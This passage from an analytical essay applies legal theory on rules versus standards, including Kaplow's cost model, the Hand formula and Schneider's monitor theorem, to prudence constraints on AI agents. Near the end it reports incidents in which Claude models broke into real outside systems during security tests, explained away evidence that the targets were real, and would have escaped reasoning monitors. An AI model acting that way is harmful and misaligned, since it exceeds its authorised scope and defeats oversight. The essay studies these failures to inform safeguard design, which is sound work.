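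These results weaken the claim that trustees bought shares simply because the law now allowed it. They do not establish that beneficiaries were better off, and Schanzenbach and Sitkoff expressly decline to say whether the new mix of assets was the best one. The data cover banks, not individual trusts, so a bank with sensible averages could still have handled some accounts badly. Sterk's concern about protection also remains, because a beneficiary can check a portfolio against a list far more easily than she can prove that a strategy was unreasonable.

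### Rules that lasted

Other attempts to replace "be careful" with rules have been more successful, including an Illinois statute that was in force at Pokora's crossing. It required every locomotive to carry a bell of at least thirty pounds and a steam whistle, and required the crew to start sounding one of them at least eighty rods (a quarter of a mile) before a road and continue until the train reached it. Cardozo relied on this rule when he said that a driver could take some assurance from silence. Some states, notably Pennsylvania, also required drivers to stop at every crossing, however clear the view. Most courts held that the need to stop depended on the circumstances, but federal regulations still require drivers of passenger buses to stop, look and listen at most crossings.

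Speed limits are a clearer example, because lawmakers have tried doing without them. From the end of 1995 Montana had no numerical limit for cars in daylight and required only a speed that was "reasonable and proper" in the conditions. A patrolman ticketed a driver, Rudy Stanko, for driving at 85 miles an hour, but did not say what speed would have been reasonable. In 1998 the state's supreme court held that the provision was too vague to enforce, and the next year the legislature set a limit of 75. Britain had earlier abolished its speed limit for cars under an act of 1930, and five years later introduced a limit of 30 in built-up areas.

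American workplace safety regulations require construction employers to protect workers who could fall six feet or more. If they use guardrails, the top rail must be 42 inches high, give or take three. But employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, which covers dangers that no specific rule addresses. An employer who breaks a rule may have a defence if obeying it would have created a greater hazard and there was no other way to protect the workers, which is close to Pokora's argument. Britain moved partly away from detailed safety rules after a committee under Lord Robens concluded in 1972 that the country had too many. Parliament responded in 1974 with broad duties to do what is "reasonably practicable".

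Tax is a weaker counterexample, since most tax rules create an obligation rather than replace a norm of prudence. The depreciation rules come closest to replacing one. American businesses used to argue with the tax authorities about how long a particular machine would last, and so how much they could reasonably deduct each year for wear. In 1981 Congress fixed the period for whole classes of equipment. A computer now has a five-year life for tax purposes, even if it breaks in the second year or is still in use in the tenth. The rule is wrong about many computers, but the errors are small sums of money and partly cancel out.

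Frequency partly explains these successes, because the effort of writing a rule is easier to justify when millions of people will use it (see the argument from cost). But it cannot be the whole explanation, because trustees invested constantly for more than 250 years and the rules for them were still bad. The long survival of those rules is also a reason not to treat the traffic code's age as proof of its quality.

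A more important difference is how much harm a rule does when it doesn't fit the case. Blowing a whistle at an empty crossing does almost no harm, and driving at 55 on a road that would be safe at 65 adds a few minutes to the trip. Getting out of a truck between two railway tracks could be fatal. The harm from the legal lists was harder to see, because a trust could lose purchasing power for decades without any single loss that a beneficiary would notice.

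The lasting rules also cover dangers that depend less on the surroundings. A guardrail prevents falls on most building sites, whereas the risk that a share adds depends on what the trust already owns. Most of these rules also leave the duty of care in place. A driver who does 50 in thick fog can be guilty of careless driving even if the limit is 55. By contrast, the legal lists and the categories that followed them also defined, in practice, what was safe, so a trustee who had bought government bonds had little reason to ask whether they suited the trust.

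This distinction separates two rules for the company's agent. A ban on publishing passwords would almost never block anything useful, and it would not imply that everything else is harmless to publish. A rule that approves deleting any file unchanged for a year is more like a legal list. It treats one visible property of the file as proof that deleting it is prudent, so the agent would delete the exports without checking whether another copy existed.

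## The argument from cost

Working out in advance what a norm requires takes time and money, and for many situations nobody will ever use the answer. Leaving the norm general postpones that expense until a case arises, and avoids it if none does. In his article on rules and standards, Kaplow models this trade-off for lawmakers.

### Writing, advice and enforcement

In the model, lawmakers write the law, people considering an action may pay for legal advice, and courts or officials enforce the law. A rule costs more to write than a standard. Before lawmakers can list the chemicals that businesses may not pour down the drain, they have to find out how poisonous each one is and what safer disposal would cost. If they only forbid "unreasonable" disposal, they can skip that research, but lawyers will have to do some of it when they advise clients, and courts when they hear cases. Korobkin describes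 the costs of rules as front-loaded and those of standards as back-loaded. Lawmakers pay only once to write a rule, however many people act under it, while the extra costs of a standard keep recurring.

The simplest version of the model assumes that nobody seeks advice and that courts do not rely on earlier decisions. Let *k* be the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a standard, *n* the number of people who act, *p* the chance that any one act leads to a proceeding, and *e* the extra cost of each proceeding under the standard. Courts can expect *n*·*p* proceedings, so the standard adds *n*·*p*·*e* to the cost of enforcement. The rule costs more than the standard when

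*k* > *n*·*p*·*e*.

Kaplow's example contrasts chemicals that dry cleaners use every day with chemicals that hardly anyone uses. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that 20,000 dry cleaners dispose of the same solvent, that one in a hundred ends up in a proceeding, and that each proceeding under a standard needs an extra $5,000 of expert evidence. The standard adds $1 million to enforcement costs. If a study of the solvent costs $300,000, lawmakers should pay for it and write a rule. Now suppose that only ten laboratories use some other chemical. The study still costs $300,000, but the standard adds only $500 to expected enforcement costs, so the rule would cost 600 times what it saves.

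If everyone who acts consults a lawyer first, and the lawyer charges *a* more to interpret the standard than to look up the rule, the rule costs more than the standard only when *k* > *n*·(*a* + *p*·*e*). The extra cost of advice can easily exceed the extra cost of enforcement, because everyone may pay for advice while only a few people face a proceeding. An extra $100 for each of the 20,000 dry cleaners comes to $2 million, twice the extra cost of all the proceedings.

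People may also look up a rule but not find out how a court would apply a standard. Posner (1997), in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, considers this plausible because a lawyer can read a rule in the code but must study past cases to predict how a court will apply a standard. A rule then has the further benefit that people take better precautions. But some people look up neither, some look up only the rule and some investigate both, so lawmakers would also need to know how many people are in each group.

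Standards are not always harder to learn than rules. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer who wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near some houses. If the law permits dumping where the benefits exceed the costs, he may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. But if it requires only what is normal in his trade, he probably knows that already, and even a moderately complex rule might take him longer to learn. A prudence norm can resemble either of these standards. Careful engineers mostly know what other careful engineers do, but common practice does not determine what is prudent when a whole trade is careless.

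### Why frequency matters

The relevant frequency is that of a particular set of facts, which may be low even when the activity is common. Road accidents happen every day, but speeds, sight lines, weather and warnings differ so much that a particular combination may almost never recur. Kaplow uses this to explain why negligence law relies on a standard. He argues that lawmakers could in principle work out in advance whatever a court can work out after an accident, but they would have to do so for an enormous number of situations, most of which would never occur. On his view, calling rules "infeasible" in such a field mostly means that each situation is too rare to be worth the trouble.

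The Supreme Court's retreat from the rule about getting out at railway crossings fits this explanation fairly well. Drivers crossed railways constantly, but few of them faced a crossing like Pokora's. A legislature could have studied the layout of that crossing and prescribed what to do there, but it would have had to do the same for thousands of others, whereas juries could deal with only the few where somebody was hurt.

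If Kaplow is right, the argument from cost shows that compiling rules for rare cases in advance is wasteful, not that it is impossible, which may be less than a defender of the thesis wants. It also gives a reason to compile rules for common cases, and it would no longer support case-by-case judgment if someone found a way to write rules with little enough effort. Kaplow's answer to the charge of infeasibility assumes that lawmakers can get in advance the information that a court would have afterwards. They can learn how toxic a solvent is, since that is the same in every shop, but they can't so easily learn what a driver could see on a particular morning.

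### Counting an agent's actions

Applying Kaplow's inequality to AI agents, which he did not write about, requires redefining its terms. Here *n* is the number of actions of one kind that a company's agents propose, and *p* is the share of them that the company reviews. The extra cost *e* is how much more it costs to judge an action against the prudence norm than to check it against a rule. The cost *k* covers finding out what the rule should be, writing it and testing it.

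Suppose an engineer needs two hours, at a total cost of $200, to write and test a rule that identifies cached files a program can regenerate and allows agents to delete them. Suppose also that having a language model review a proposed deletion costs two cents, while checking it against the rule costs practically nothing. The rule breaks even once it has replaced $200 ÷ $0.02 = 10,000 reviews. If the company would otherwise review every such deletion, that takes twenty days when its agents propose 500 a day and about 192 years when they propose one a week.

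These prices are assumptions, and the break-even point depends heavily on them. Two cents might pay for a model to read the command and a short explanation. A reviewer that also searched for backups and read the schedule of audit jobs might cost fifty cents, and the rule would then pay for itself after 400 cases. If each review took $10 of an employee's time, twenty cases would be enough. A company that relies on people to judge its agents' actions therefore has much more reason to write rules than one that relies on a model.

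The rough equivalent of advice is the computation an agent may spend working out whether the reviewer will accept a plan, or drawing up a second plan after a refusal. If this adds one cent per action under the standard, the break-even point falls from 10,000 cases to about 6,700.

Rules also need maintenance. Korobkin points out that leaving a safety device off a product may become unreasonable once the device gets cheaper. Lawmakers would therefore have to keep amending a rule about such devices, but not a standard that requires cost-justified precautions. A company's servers change faster than most products. If an engineer spends $50 of time a month keeping the rule for cached files up to date, the rule has to replace 2,500 reviews a month to cover that cost.

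Agents differ from people in both *p* and *e*. Courts examine a tiny share of careless acts at great expense, whereas a company can have a model review every action its agents propose for a few cents each. Reviewing a high share of actions favours rules, but the low price of each review favours standards. Suppose that one risky act in a thousand leads to a lawsuit, and that applying a standard adds $50,000 to the cost of each lawsuit. The standard then adds an average of $50 per act, which is 2,500 times the price of a two-cent model review. On these figures, the case for leaving a norm general is much stronger for agents than for people.

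The company could save money by reviewing only some of the actions, though agents might learn to exploit the gaps. In *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, Almendares and Gilbert (2021) studied states that sometimes lack the capacity to enforce their laws. When a state ignores open violations of a rule, people learn fairly clearly that it cannot enforce the rule. When a state ignores conduct that may have violated a standard, people learn less, because the conduct may have been lawful, and this uncertainty can keep them complying. The comparison holds only for agents that adjust their behaviour to what has gone unpunished, as an agent might if developers keep training it on the results of its work.

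### Where the numbers come from

Posner's main objection to Kaplow's model is that lawmakers could not use it. Before deciding whether to write a rule, they would have to estimate the chance of accidents with and without good advice, the harm each accident would do, the price of lawyers and the cost of trials. Finding these numbers costs money. A legislature could save some by guessing, but deciding whether guessing is good enough is another decision about how to spend its resources, and so on without end. If it held hearings thorough enough to supply every number, it would know what the rule should say and might as well enact it.

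Posner also finds that courts do not behave as the model implies. A court may derive a rule when earlier decisions on a recurring set of facts agree, but it tends to leave a standard in place when those decisions are few or inconsistent. Legislatures mostly copy older laws. Posner thinks the endless regress is hard to ignore when a theory's whole purpose is to save lawmakers effort, though he does not regard it as fatal to economics in general.

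The objection is weaker for a company with good logs. It can start by reviewing each case and counting them, so it does not have to predict how often its agents will try to delete cached files. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who does not know how many days she will ski decides each morning whether to rent skis or buy a pair. If she buys once her rental payments equal the purchase price, she never spends more than twice what she would have spent if she had known the number of days in advance. Similarly, the company can review cases of one kind until it has spent $200 on them and then write the rule. If fewer than 10,000 cases arise, it has used the cheaper method. If more arise, it spends $400 instead of the $200 it would have spent by writing the rule at the start.

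This guarantee covers only the cost of writing and reviewing. It also requires somebody to recognise which cases are of the same kind, which is part of the work of writing a rule. A log may contain 10,000 deletions, but they are of different kinds if prudence depended on a backup in some, an audit in others and another team's plans in the rest. If they fall into 500 kinds of equal size, each kind has only twenty cases. At two cents a review, reviewing all twenty costs 40 cents, far too little to justify a $200 rule.

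### The cost of mistakes

Kaplow gives the rule and the standard the same content by assuming that the lawmakers who write the rule reach the same answer a court would have reached later. This isolates the effect of when the content is decided, but it leaves out the most common complaint about rules, which is that they give wrong answers. Korobkin includes these mistakes under "undesirable behavior costs", along with the harm that results when people misunderstand the law or courts misapply it.

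The inequality can also include the cost of mistakes. Let *N* be the number of cases the company reviews, and let *m* be how much more the rule's mistakes cost than the reviewer's, on average per case. The rule is then more expensive when *k* > *N*·(*e* − *m*). If *m* is larger than *e*, the right-hand side is negative and the rule never breaks even. More frequent cases then increase the loss, because the rule repeats its mistakes more often.

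The rule that approves deleting any file unchanged for a year might wrongly approve one more deletion in every 10,000 than a reviewer would. If each such deletion destroys $20,000 worth of data, the average loss is $2 per case, a hundred times the two cents saved by skipping a review. False denials can also cost more than the rule saves, though by a smaller margin. If the rule blocks one prudent deletion in a hundred, and an engineer spends $8 worth of time approving it by hand, the average cost is eight cents per case, four times the price of a review.

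A more detailed rule would make fewer mistakes but cost more to write. An engineer who spent $2,000 learning about audits, backups and ownership might remove most of the errors from the rule about old files. Even if the rule then made no more mistakes than the reviewer, the break-even point would rise to 100,000 cases.

A rule can also save money by preventing a reviewer's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer would wrongly allow one in 10,000 attempts to publish the company's passwords, each publication would cost $1 million, and a $200 rule would block every attempt. The reviewer's mistakes would cost an average of $100 per attempt, so the rule would pay for itself by the second attempt. A rare case can therefore be worth compiling if the harm is large and a simple test identifies it reliably. How often a case occurs matters most when the rule and the reviewer are about equally accurate.

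### A command for every situation

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict that the trade-off Kaplow described will disappear. In their account, lawmakers will state a complex goal, and machines using predictive technology will translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". When somebody faces a legal choice, a machine will send them the command for their exact circumstances, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. It tells people clearly what to do, as a rule does, but fits the context, as a standard is meant to.

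A legislature could, for example, decide to keep road deaths below a certain number, and a system could then work out how fast each driver may go, given the road, the weather and the hour. The driver would see the limit on the dashboard instead of having to guess what a court might later think reasonable. In Kaplow's terms, prediction makes *k* so small that it becomes worthwhile for lawmakers to settle even the rarest situation beforehand. If this happened with prudence norms for agents, the argument from cost would no longer support the thesis.

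But it matters whether the catalogue exists before anyone needs it. A stored list of commands for every situation would be impossibly long, for the same reason that a full table of a reviewer's verdicts would be. A more practical system would work out each command when the driver reached the road or the agent proposed the deletion. The driver would not notice any difference, but the system would be applying the legislature's goal to a particular case after it had arisen. For an agent, that is plan-time review by a machine. Such micro-directives are compatible with the modest version of the thesis, since they let judgment take little time or effort but do not complete it in advance.

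The machines also need a goal precise enough to optimise. In a later article, Casey and Niblett acknowledge that lawmakers would have to state the law's objective at the start, with a precision nobody has needed before. (They also disclose that Niblett co-founded Blue J Legal, a start-up that applies machine learning to law.) The technology cannot supply the objective. "Keep deaths below this number" is a usable target, though it ignores the value of getting to work on time. "Act as a careful person would" leaves open how to weigh lost files against a stopped server. Somebody would have to settle that before a machine could generate the commands, and this is some of the hardest work in compiling a prudence norm.

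### Replies from lawyers

Some published replies would apply even if micro-directives were free and accurate. Endicott and Yeung (2021) argue in *The Death of Law* that replacing rules and standards with particular commands would abolish law instead of improving it. Law governs through general rules, whereas directing each person separately is a form of management. They think a state should use such commands only where it can still treat people as capable of running their own lives and officials can still give reasons for what they do on the community's behalf.

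Endicott and Yeung do not reject every use of automated assessment of individuals. A blood-alcohol limit for drivers is easy for police to apply, but it lets some badly impaired people drive and stops others who would have been safe. A ban on driving while "unduly dangerous" would in principle match the law's purpose perfectly, but it would leave drivers at the mercy of the officials who applied it. Endicott and Yeung accept that a system assessing each person's actual driving in real time could avoid both problems. But they would not let a machine's prediction of who is competent to vote replace the voting age.

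Endicott and Yeung also discuss a proposal by Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz that, when someone dies without a will, an algorithm should infer from their online behaviour who they would have wanted to inherit. Endicott and Yeung observe that if the law aimed only to satisfy preferences, the algorithm might as well overrule written wills whenever its predictions were better. They think that view mistakes the law's purpose, which is to give people the power to decide what happens to their property.

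Much of this reply concerns what a state owes to people, so it gives a company little reason to avoid issuing its agent a separate command for every directory. The point about wills applies better to agents. A model may correctly predict that the team that owns the exports would agree to delete them, but the team still has not agreed. If a careful engineer would have asked, the agent should ask too, even if it can predict the answer accurately and with little computation.

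Fagan and Levmore (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion*, raise the more practical difficulty that machine learning is less impressive when the future is unlike the past. They are replying to the common expectation that it will move law from standards towards finely tuned rules. Their point bears on the argument from cost because the cases with the most data are the frequent ones, which were already worth compiling. For a combination of facts that has never occurred, there may be no past results to learn the right command from. Language models weaken the objection somewhat, since they can often handle a new situation sensibly by using knowledge of related ones. But a model that can do this when it writes commands in advance can also do it when it reviews an action.

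The dispute has continued over a similar programme in *The Legal Singularity*, a 2023 book by Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie. Markou (2026) describes it as an attempt to reorganise law around computational specification and real-time prediction. According to Markou, Aidid and Alarie divide their critics into "essentialists" and rule-of-law theorists and answer each group on its own terms. He therefore develops a structural critique that he thinks their defences do not answer.

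### Cheaper judgment

Casey and Niblett concentrate on how technology lowers the cost of precise commands, but it also lowers the cost of judging cases. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that computation makes standards more attractive. Standards let the law evolve as courts meet new facts, but they leave people uncertain about what a court will decide. That uncertainty shrinks as computers get better at searching past decisions and predicting new ones. In Kaplow's model, better prediction reduces *a*, the extra cost of advice under a standard.

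For a company's agents, the break-even point depends on the ratio of *k* to *e*, so it does not change if both fall by the same proportion. If AI cuts the cost of writing the rule for cached files from $200 to $2, and the cost of a review from 2 cents to 0.02 cents, the company still needs 10,000 cases to break even. But the two costs may fall by different proportions. Suppose half of the original $200 pays for an engineer to consult other teams and approve the rule, and the other half pays for work that a model can do. If the price of AI falls by 90%, the rule costs $110 and a review costs 0.2 cents. The break-even point rises to 55,000 cases, so cheaper AI favours review. If instead each review requires a phone call to the owner of the files, but a model can write and test the rule alone, cheaper AI favours the rule.

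Agents will also do more as they become cheaper. If the price of a review falls tenfold and the company's agents propose ten times as many actions of the same kind, the total cost of review stays the same, and rules for the most common actions save as much as before.

Low costs may also change which form of decision people want. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* contrasts "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, with "codified justice". It predicts that AI judging will encourage a shift towards codified justice by offering efficiency and at least an appearance of impartiality. A company might likewise come to prefer whatever its systems can check quickly and uniformly, and gradually stop asking what a careful engineer would do. The norm would then have changed, and the savings would not be evidence that anyone had compiled the original one.

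As both *k* and *e* approach zero, the inequality depends almost entirely on *m*, the difference in the cost of mistakes. For the 400 gigabytes of exports, a two-cent review that finds the audit job would still be better than a rule that costs nothing to write but checks only a file's age.

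## The argument from missing facts

The argument from missing facts starts from failures like that of the file-age rule, which doesn't account for the yearly audit. Whether an act is prudent depends on how likely it is to do harm, how bad the harm would be, how burdensome it would be to avoid and what else the person could do. These depend on circumstances that differ between servers and change from day to day. But whoever writes a constraint in advance has to choose which features of an action it tests, and the constraint must then treat any two actions that share those features the same way. If only one of them is prudent, the constraint gets one of them wrong.

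The argument matters only where plausible facts would change the answer, so it has little force against a ban on publishing the company's passwords.

### The barge and the formula

The best-known statement of what prudence depends on comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1947. In a strong wind in New York Harbor in January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the lines holding six barges to a pier. They did it badly, and the barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she sank with her cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore the previous afternoon. The court had to decide whether his absence made the barge's owner partly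 responsible for the loss.

Hand went through more than a dozen earlier cases. Courts had blamed an owner whose bargee left despite storm warnings, and another whose bargee went ashore for breakfast when dock workers were likely to cast off his lines. They had excused an owner whose bargee was away for the night with no danger in sight. Hand concluded that there could be no general rule about when a bargee must be aboard, because the owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting injury and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for failing to take a precaution when

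*B* < *P*·*L*.

Strictly, *P* should be the amount by which leaving out the precaution raises the chance of harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping a man aboard for an afternoon costs $10 and an accident while he is away would cost $20,000. If his absence adds one chance in 10,000 of an accident, the expected loss is $2 and he may go ashore. If it adds one chance in 500, the expected loss is $40 and he should stay.

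Hand wrote that the likelihood of a barge breaking loose and the damage it would do "vary with the place and time", and are greater in a storm or a crowded harbour. Keeping a bargee aboard is also a burden, since he has to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that, in a harbour busy with wartime traffic, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight unless he had an excuse for being away. Hand's one-line formula was fixed, but the values that decided the case depended on conditions in the harbour that day.

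### Critics of the formula

Many lawyers deny that prudence is a comparison of costs and benefits. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, found that Hand mentioned such a test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and argues that he never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent. (This Posner is the judge Richard Posner, not Kaplow's critic.) In a 1940 case about a car accident, Hand wrote that the factors could not in practice be quantified and that weighing them involved a "choice between incommensurables".

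Wright's deeper objection is that the formula leaves out who puts whom at risk, and for whose benefit. Most people think it wrong to expose others to a substantial danger for private gain, even if the gain is larger than the expected loss. They also praise a rescuer who takes a greater risk than the formula would justify, unless the attempt was foolhardy. Zipursky (2007), in *Sleight of Hand*, also denies that negligence means what the formula says, and begins to describe the prudent person in terms of a special competency in civil life. Another alternative keeps the formula but compares burdens and losses person by person instead of adding them up. Atiq (2026), in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, discusses a company that did not childproof its cigarette lighters, although doing so would have cost $50 million and prevented at least $200 million in losses. In a person-by-person comparison,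 it also matters that each buyer would have paid very little, while a fire could kill a child.

Jaeger (2025), in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, tested how ordinary people judge such cases. In five experiments, 1,046 participants read short accounts of accidents that gave the burden of the precaution and the probability and size of the harm. They judged defendants more harshly when *B* was less than *P*·*L*, as the formula predicts. But they also judged defendants more harshly as the risk grew, especially its probability, whether or not the formula required the precaution. They did so even when Jaeger told them what a cost-benefit analysis recommended.

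These objections do little to help compile a prudence norm. If Wright is correct, a reviewer of the agent's deletion has to know who owns the exports and whether they accepted the risk, as well as the chance and size of the loss. The strictest Kantian theory that Jaeger describes requires fewer facts, because it holds that imposing a significant risk on others without their consent is unreasonable however burdensome a precaution would be. Even on that view, somebody has to find out how large the risk is on this server.

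### A hundred identical commands

Suppose agents propose the same command to delete a directory on 100 servers. On 90 servers the directory is a cache that a program can rebuild, and on the other ten it holds the only copy of some files. A test that depends only on the command must give all 100 proposals the same verdict, so it either allows ten harmful deletions or wrongly blocks 90 safe ones. Choosing at random does not help, since allowing a share *q* of the proposals produces an average of 10*q* + 90(1 − *q*) errors, which is never less than ten.

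The same reasoning gives a minimum for any fixed set of features. Sort all the proposed actions into groups whose members have the same features, and let group *i* contain *s*ᵢ prudent actions and *d*ᵢ imprudent ones. The test makes at least as many errors in each group as the smaller of these numbers, so

minimum errors = Σᵢ min(*s*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ).

Without further information, neither training nor better reasoning can reduce the number of errors below this minimum. Testing an additional feature splits the groups, which can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose programs usually leave a marker file in the caches they create. The marker is present in 88 of the 90 caches, and also in one of the ten directories that hold an only copy, because somebody saved results in an old cache. A test that allows deletion only where it finds the marker makes three errors instead of ten.

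| Directory | Rebuildable cache | Only copy | Verdict with fewest errors | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker present | 88 | 1 | Allow | 1 missed danger |
| No marker | 2 | 9 | Block | 2 false denials |

Counting errors treats a lost file and a wasted minute as equally bad. If a missed danger costs *c*ₘ and a false denial costs *c*_f, the test should block a group whenever *c*ₘ·*d*ᵢ is greater than *c*_f·*s*ᵢ. It should therefore block all 100 commands without the marker if a missed danger costs more than nine times as much as a false denial. With the earlier figures of $20,000 for destroyed data and $8 for an engineer's time, blocking them all makes 90 errors and costs $720, while allowing them all makes ten errors and costs $200,000.

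With these weights, the marker saves the company nothing, even though it cuts the number of errors by 70%. Allowing the 89 marked deletions would destroy an only copy, at a cost of $20,000, while blocking them would cost $704 in false denials, so the company should block them too. Relying on the marker would save money only if there were more than 2,500 marked caches for every marked only copy.

### Rules that check the facts

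This calculation does not show that judgment is better than rules as such. A human reviewer who knew only the command would face the same minimum, and a rule can name facts for a program to look up when the agent proposes the action, as in "Deny unless a backup is verified." (The section on rule lists covers how far deployed permission rules do this.) The rule's author chooses the test in advance and the program checks the fact later, just as a speed limit is set before any driver's speed is measured. This defeats the simplest version of the argument, which confuses not knowing a fact in advance with not knowing which fact will matter.

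The remaining question is whether anyone can list all the facts that will matter. Companies seldom back up caches, so the backup rule would probably block most of the 90 harmless deletions. An exception for files that a program can rebuild would fix this, but it would also allow deletion when rebuilding takes three days and customers need the files tonight. A verified backup may not be enough either, if it copies deletions automatically and will lose the same files at midnight. Even if the backup is sound, a court may have ordered the company to preserve the original. The rule's author can add each of these conditions but cannot be sure that the list is complete. Adding "and no other circumstance makes deletion unwise" to cover any omissions would turn the rule back into a standard.

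Courts also kept drawing new distinctions in the barge cases. Two years after *Carroll Towing*, the same court excused the owner of a railway float that had broken loose with nobody aboard. It noted that floats had no living quarters, that owners did not customarily keep a man on them and that a tug had been guarding this one earlier. A rule about bargees may have needed to account for these facts too. But Wright considers the differences between the two cases exceedingly small and the reasoning inconsistent. If that is correct, the later decision is better evidence of uneven judging than of missing facts.

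A defender of rules can answer that the list does not have to be complete. The rule's mistakes only have to do less harm than the reviewer's would, and a few facts may account for most of the harm in routine work. The company can also change the server so that fewer facts matter. If the system moves every deleted directory to another machine for thirty days, someone can usually reverse a wrong deletion in a few minutes, and most questions about audits and ownership can wait. In Hand's terms, the company has made *L* small. Where a company can do this, it is probably the best reply to the argument, but an agent also sends messages and pays invoices, which are much harder to take back.

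A case-by-case reviewer has no complete list of relevant facts either, and may never think of the audit. But a reviewer can respond to a fact that nobody listed. If the directory contains a note reading "keep until the auditors have finished", a reviewer who opens it can block the deletion. A rule that tests for backups, file age and open files would not take the note into account, even though it was there when the agent proposed the command.

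### What a monitor can enforce

A theorem in computer security limits what a program can enforce by watching another program's steps and stopping it before a violation. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, represents each possible run of the watched program as a sequence of steps, and a policy as a test on the whole set of possible runs. A policy is a "property" if the set passes exactly when each run in it passes a test that considers that run alone. Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which forbid some "bad thing" from happening. A run that violates a safety property does so after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation.

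"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property, since the monitor can record that the program has read a file and stop the next message. A ban on leaking information is not a property at all, because checking it requires looking at other possible runs. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different.

Prudence has a similar structure because it depends on what else the agent could have done. Suppose that on one server an agent can free space only by deleting some old files, and that the risk is worth taking to keep the server running. On a second server it can only move the files to an empty disk. Both actions are prudent. If prudence were a property of single runs, either action would also pass on a third server where the agent could do both. But deleting the files there is careless, because the agent could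 have moved them. The deletion involves the same steps on the first and third servers but is prudent only on the first, so no test on single runs can express the norm. The chance of harm raises the same difficulty, because it depends on the ways a run might continue, only one of which will happen.

This does not prove that nothing can enforce prudence. Schneider's result covers monitors that know only the steps of the current run, and leaves open how much more a mechanism could do with information about alternatives. Developers could also have the agent's tools report which disks are empty, so that the alternative becomes part of the recorded run, though somebody must first decide which alternatives to record. A third option is to enforce a stricter policy that is a safety property, such as a ban on every deletion without a verified backup. That would also block some prudent runs, and the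 extreme case is a policy that permits no runs at all. (A monitor can use the whole history of a run, which matters when harmless steps add up to harm, a problem for plan-time review.)

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) refine the result in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating steps that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three minutes after a failure, because it can block the login, but it cannot enforce a requirement to answer every request within three minutes, because it cannot stop time from passing. Similarly, a monitor can stop the company's agent from deleting the exports, but cannot stop the disk from filling up. If prudence requires the agent to free space before the server fails, blocking actions will not be enough.

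### Real systems taken for simulations

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Each test required the model to attack a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Attacking a real company was reckless, but a constraint that checked only the model's commands could not have distinguished that from the assigned attack on the fictional target.

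However, the missing fact was partly available. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the results from its incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed the moment when it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the system was real. The model said the system was real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about as often as before. It reliably gave up the plan only when a message stated outright that it was on the public internet. Having the facts when it acts therefore does not help an agent much if it explains them away.

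Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, further evidence that the company was real only reduced how often the model continued to engage with the company's system from 69% to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. Permission was the fact that mattered, but a rule author who had thought of this danger might well have written "attack nothing real", which would block a test that a real company had agreed to.

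None of the instructions specified which systems the models could attack. A simpler rule, blocking connections to any machine outside a fixed list, would have prevented the break-ins without anyone having to judge what was real, which counts against the strong version of the thesis. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as it had intended, would also have prevented the incidents. But that isolation was itself a constraint fixed in advance, and it failed because nobody had noticed that the tests could reach the internet.

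It also matters whether a program enforces such a rule or the model just reads it. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the named systems were in scope. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Reviewers can repeat an agent's mistakes about the facts. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. A reviewer of the agent's deletion should therefore check whether the backup exists instead of relying on the agent's account.

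### Who sets the level of caution

Two people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about what is prudent. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both like one restaurant more than twice as much as another. They can try the one they prefer, with a 50% chance of getting a table, or go to the other, where they are certain of one. Nate takes the chance and Kate does not. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds could not choose correctly for both without also knowing their attitudes to risk.

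Hand's formula does not account for whether someone could survive the loss. Paying $200 to store some files has the same expected cost as accepting a 1% chance of losing $20,000, but a small company that could not survive the loss may sensibly pay for the storage. In *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence*, Markovits makes a related criticism that the standard formula includes the average loss but not how widely the possible losses are spread.

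The attitude to risk in a prudence norm can be compiled in advance, even if facts such as the state of a backup cannot. The company could decide this year to treat a destroyed directory as 2,500 times as bad as a needless denial, and apply that ratio in every rule and review.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to decide whose attitude to risk an agent should follow. If the agent is a proxy for its user, as a personal assistant might be, it should copy the user's attitude. If it is more like an off-the-shelf tool, its developers should set its level of caution or keep that level within narrow limits. Developers have their own reasons to do this, since a reckless agent can expose them to lawsuits and damage their reputation.

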